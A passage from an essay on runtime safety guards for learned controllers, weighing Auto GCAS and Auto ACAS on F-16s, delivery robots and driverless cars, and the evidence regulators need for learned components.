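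Critics can point to the last term, accidents outside the guard's specification. If these happen once in 100,000 hours, they are ten times as common as the covered ones in this example, and even a perfect guard wouldn't prevent them. The Air Force Research Laboratory attributes 75 per cent of F-16 deaths to flying a working jet into the ground and estimates that Auto GCAS can prevent 98 per cent of those, which would leave about 26 per cent of deaths. The laboratory ranks midair collisions, which are outside Auto GCAS's specification, as the second largest category of accident.

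The last term also depends on the learned controller, so it can change with every update. The guard remains approved when the agent is replaced, but the old agent's record on hazards the guard doesn't cover no longer applies. A safety pilot can deal with those hazards on the X-62A, but drones and driverless cars whose software is updated just as freely don't have that protection.

A guard has drawbacks even for the hazards it covers. It may intervene when nothing is wrong, as pilots feared Auto GCAS would. It may also keep the plant so far from its limits that the learned controller is hardly worth having, as with the delivery robots that drove no faster under Simplex than under their backup controller alone.

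Defenders of the approach rightly point out that engineers can measure and reduce its side effects. The 1.5-second rule dealt with nuisance recoveries, and blending let a jet fly along its limits without losing control to the guard. Engineers can also add guards for uncovered hazards. The Air Force followed Auto GCAS with Auto ACAS, which prevents midair collisions by choosing among nine manoeuvres, and then with a system that combines the two, because a jet that pulls up to avoid the ground could climb into another aircraft. Singletary and colleagues handle several limits at once by guarding whichever margin is smallest.

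This answer works for hazards that engineers can express in measured quantities, such as altitude, speed or distance. It is less convincing for a construction closure on a freeway, which the guard has to recognise from cones, signs and parked police cars. That probably takes a neural network. The guard is then no longer simple, and its learned part needs the evidence that the design was meant to make unnecessary.

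For such hazards, regulators have to give some credit to learned components and decide what evidence justifies it. Zheng and colleagues point out that a model's good benchmark results don't show that the whole system behaves safely. Waymo's mileage is better evidence because it covers the complete car on real roads, but it reflects the software and roads of that period. Regulators would also need to count events such as entering a closure, which can reveal a serious weakness before anyone is hurt.
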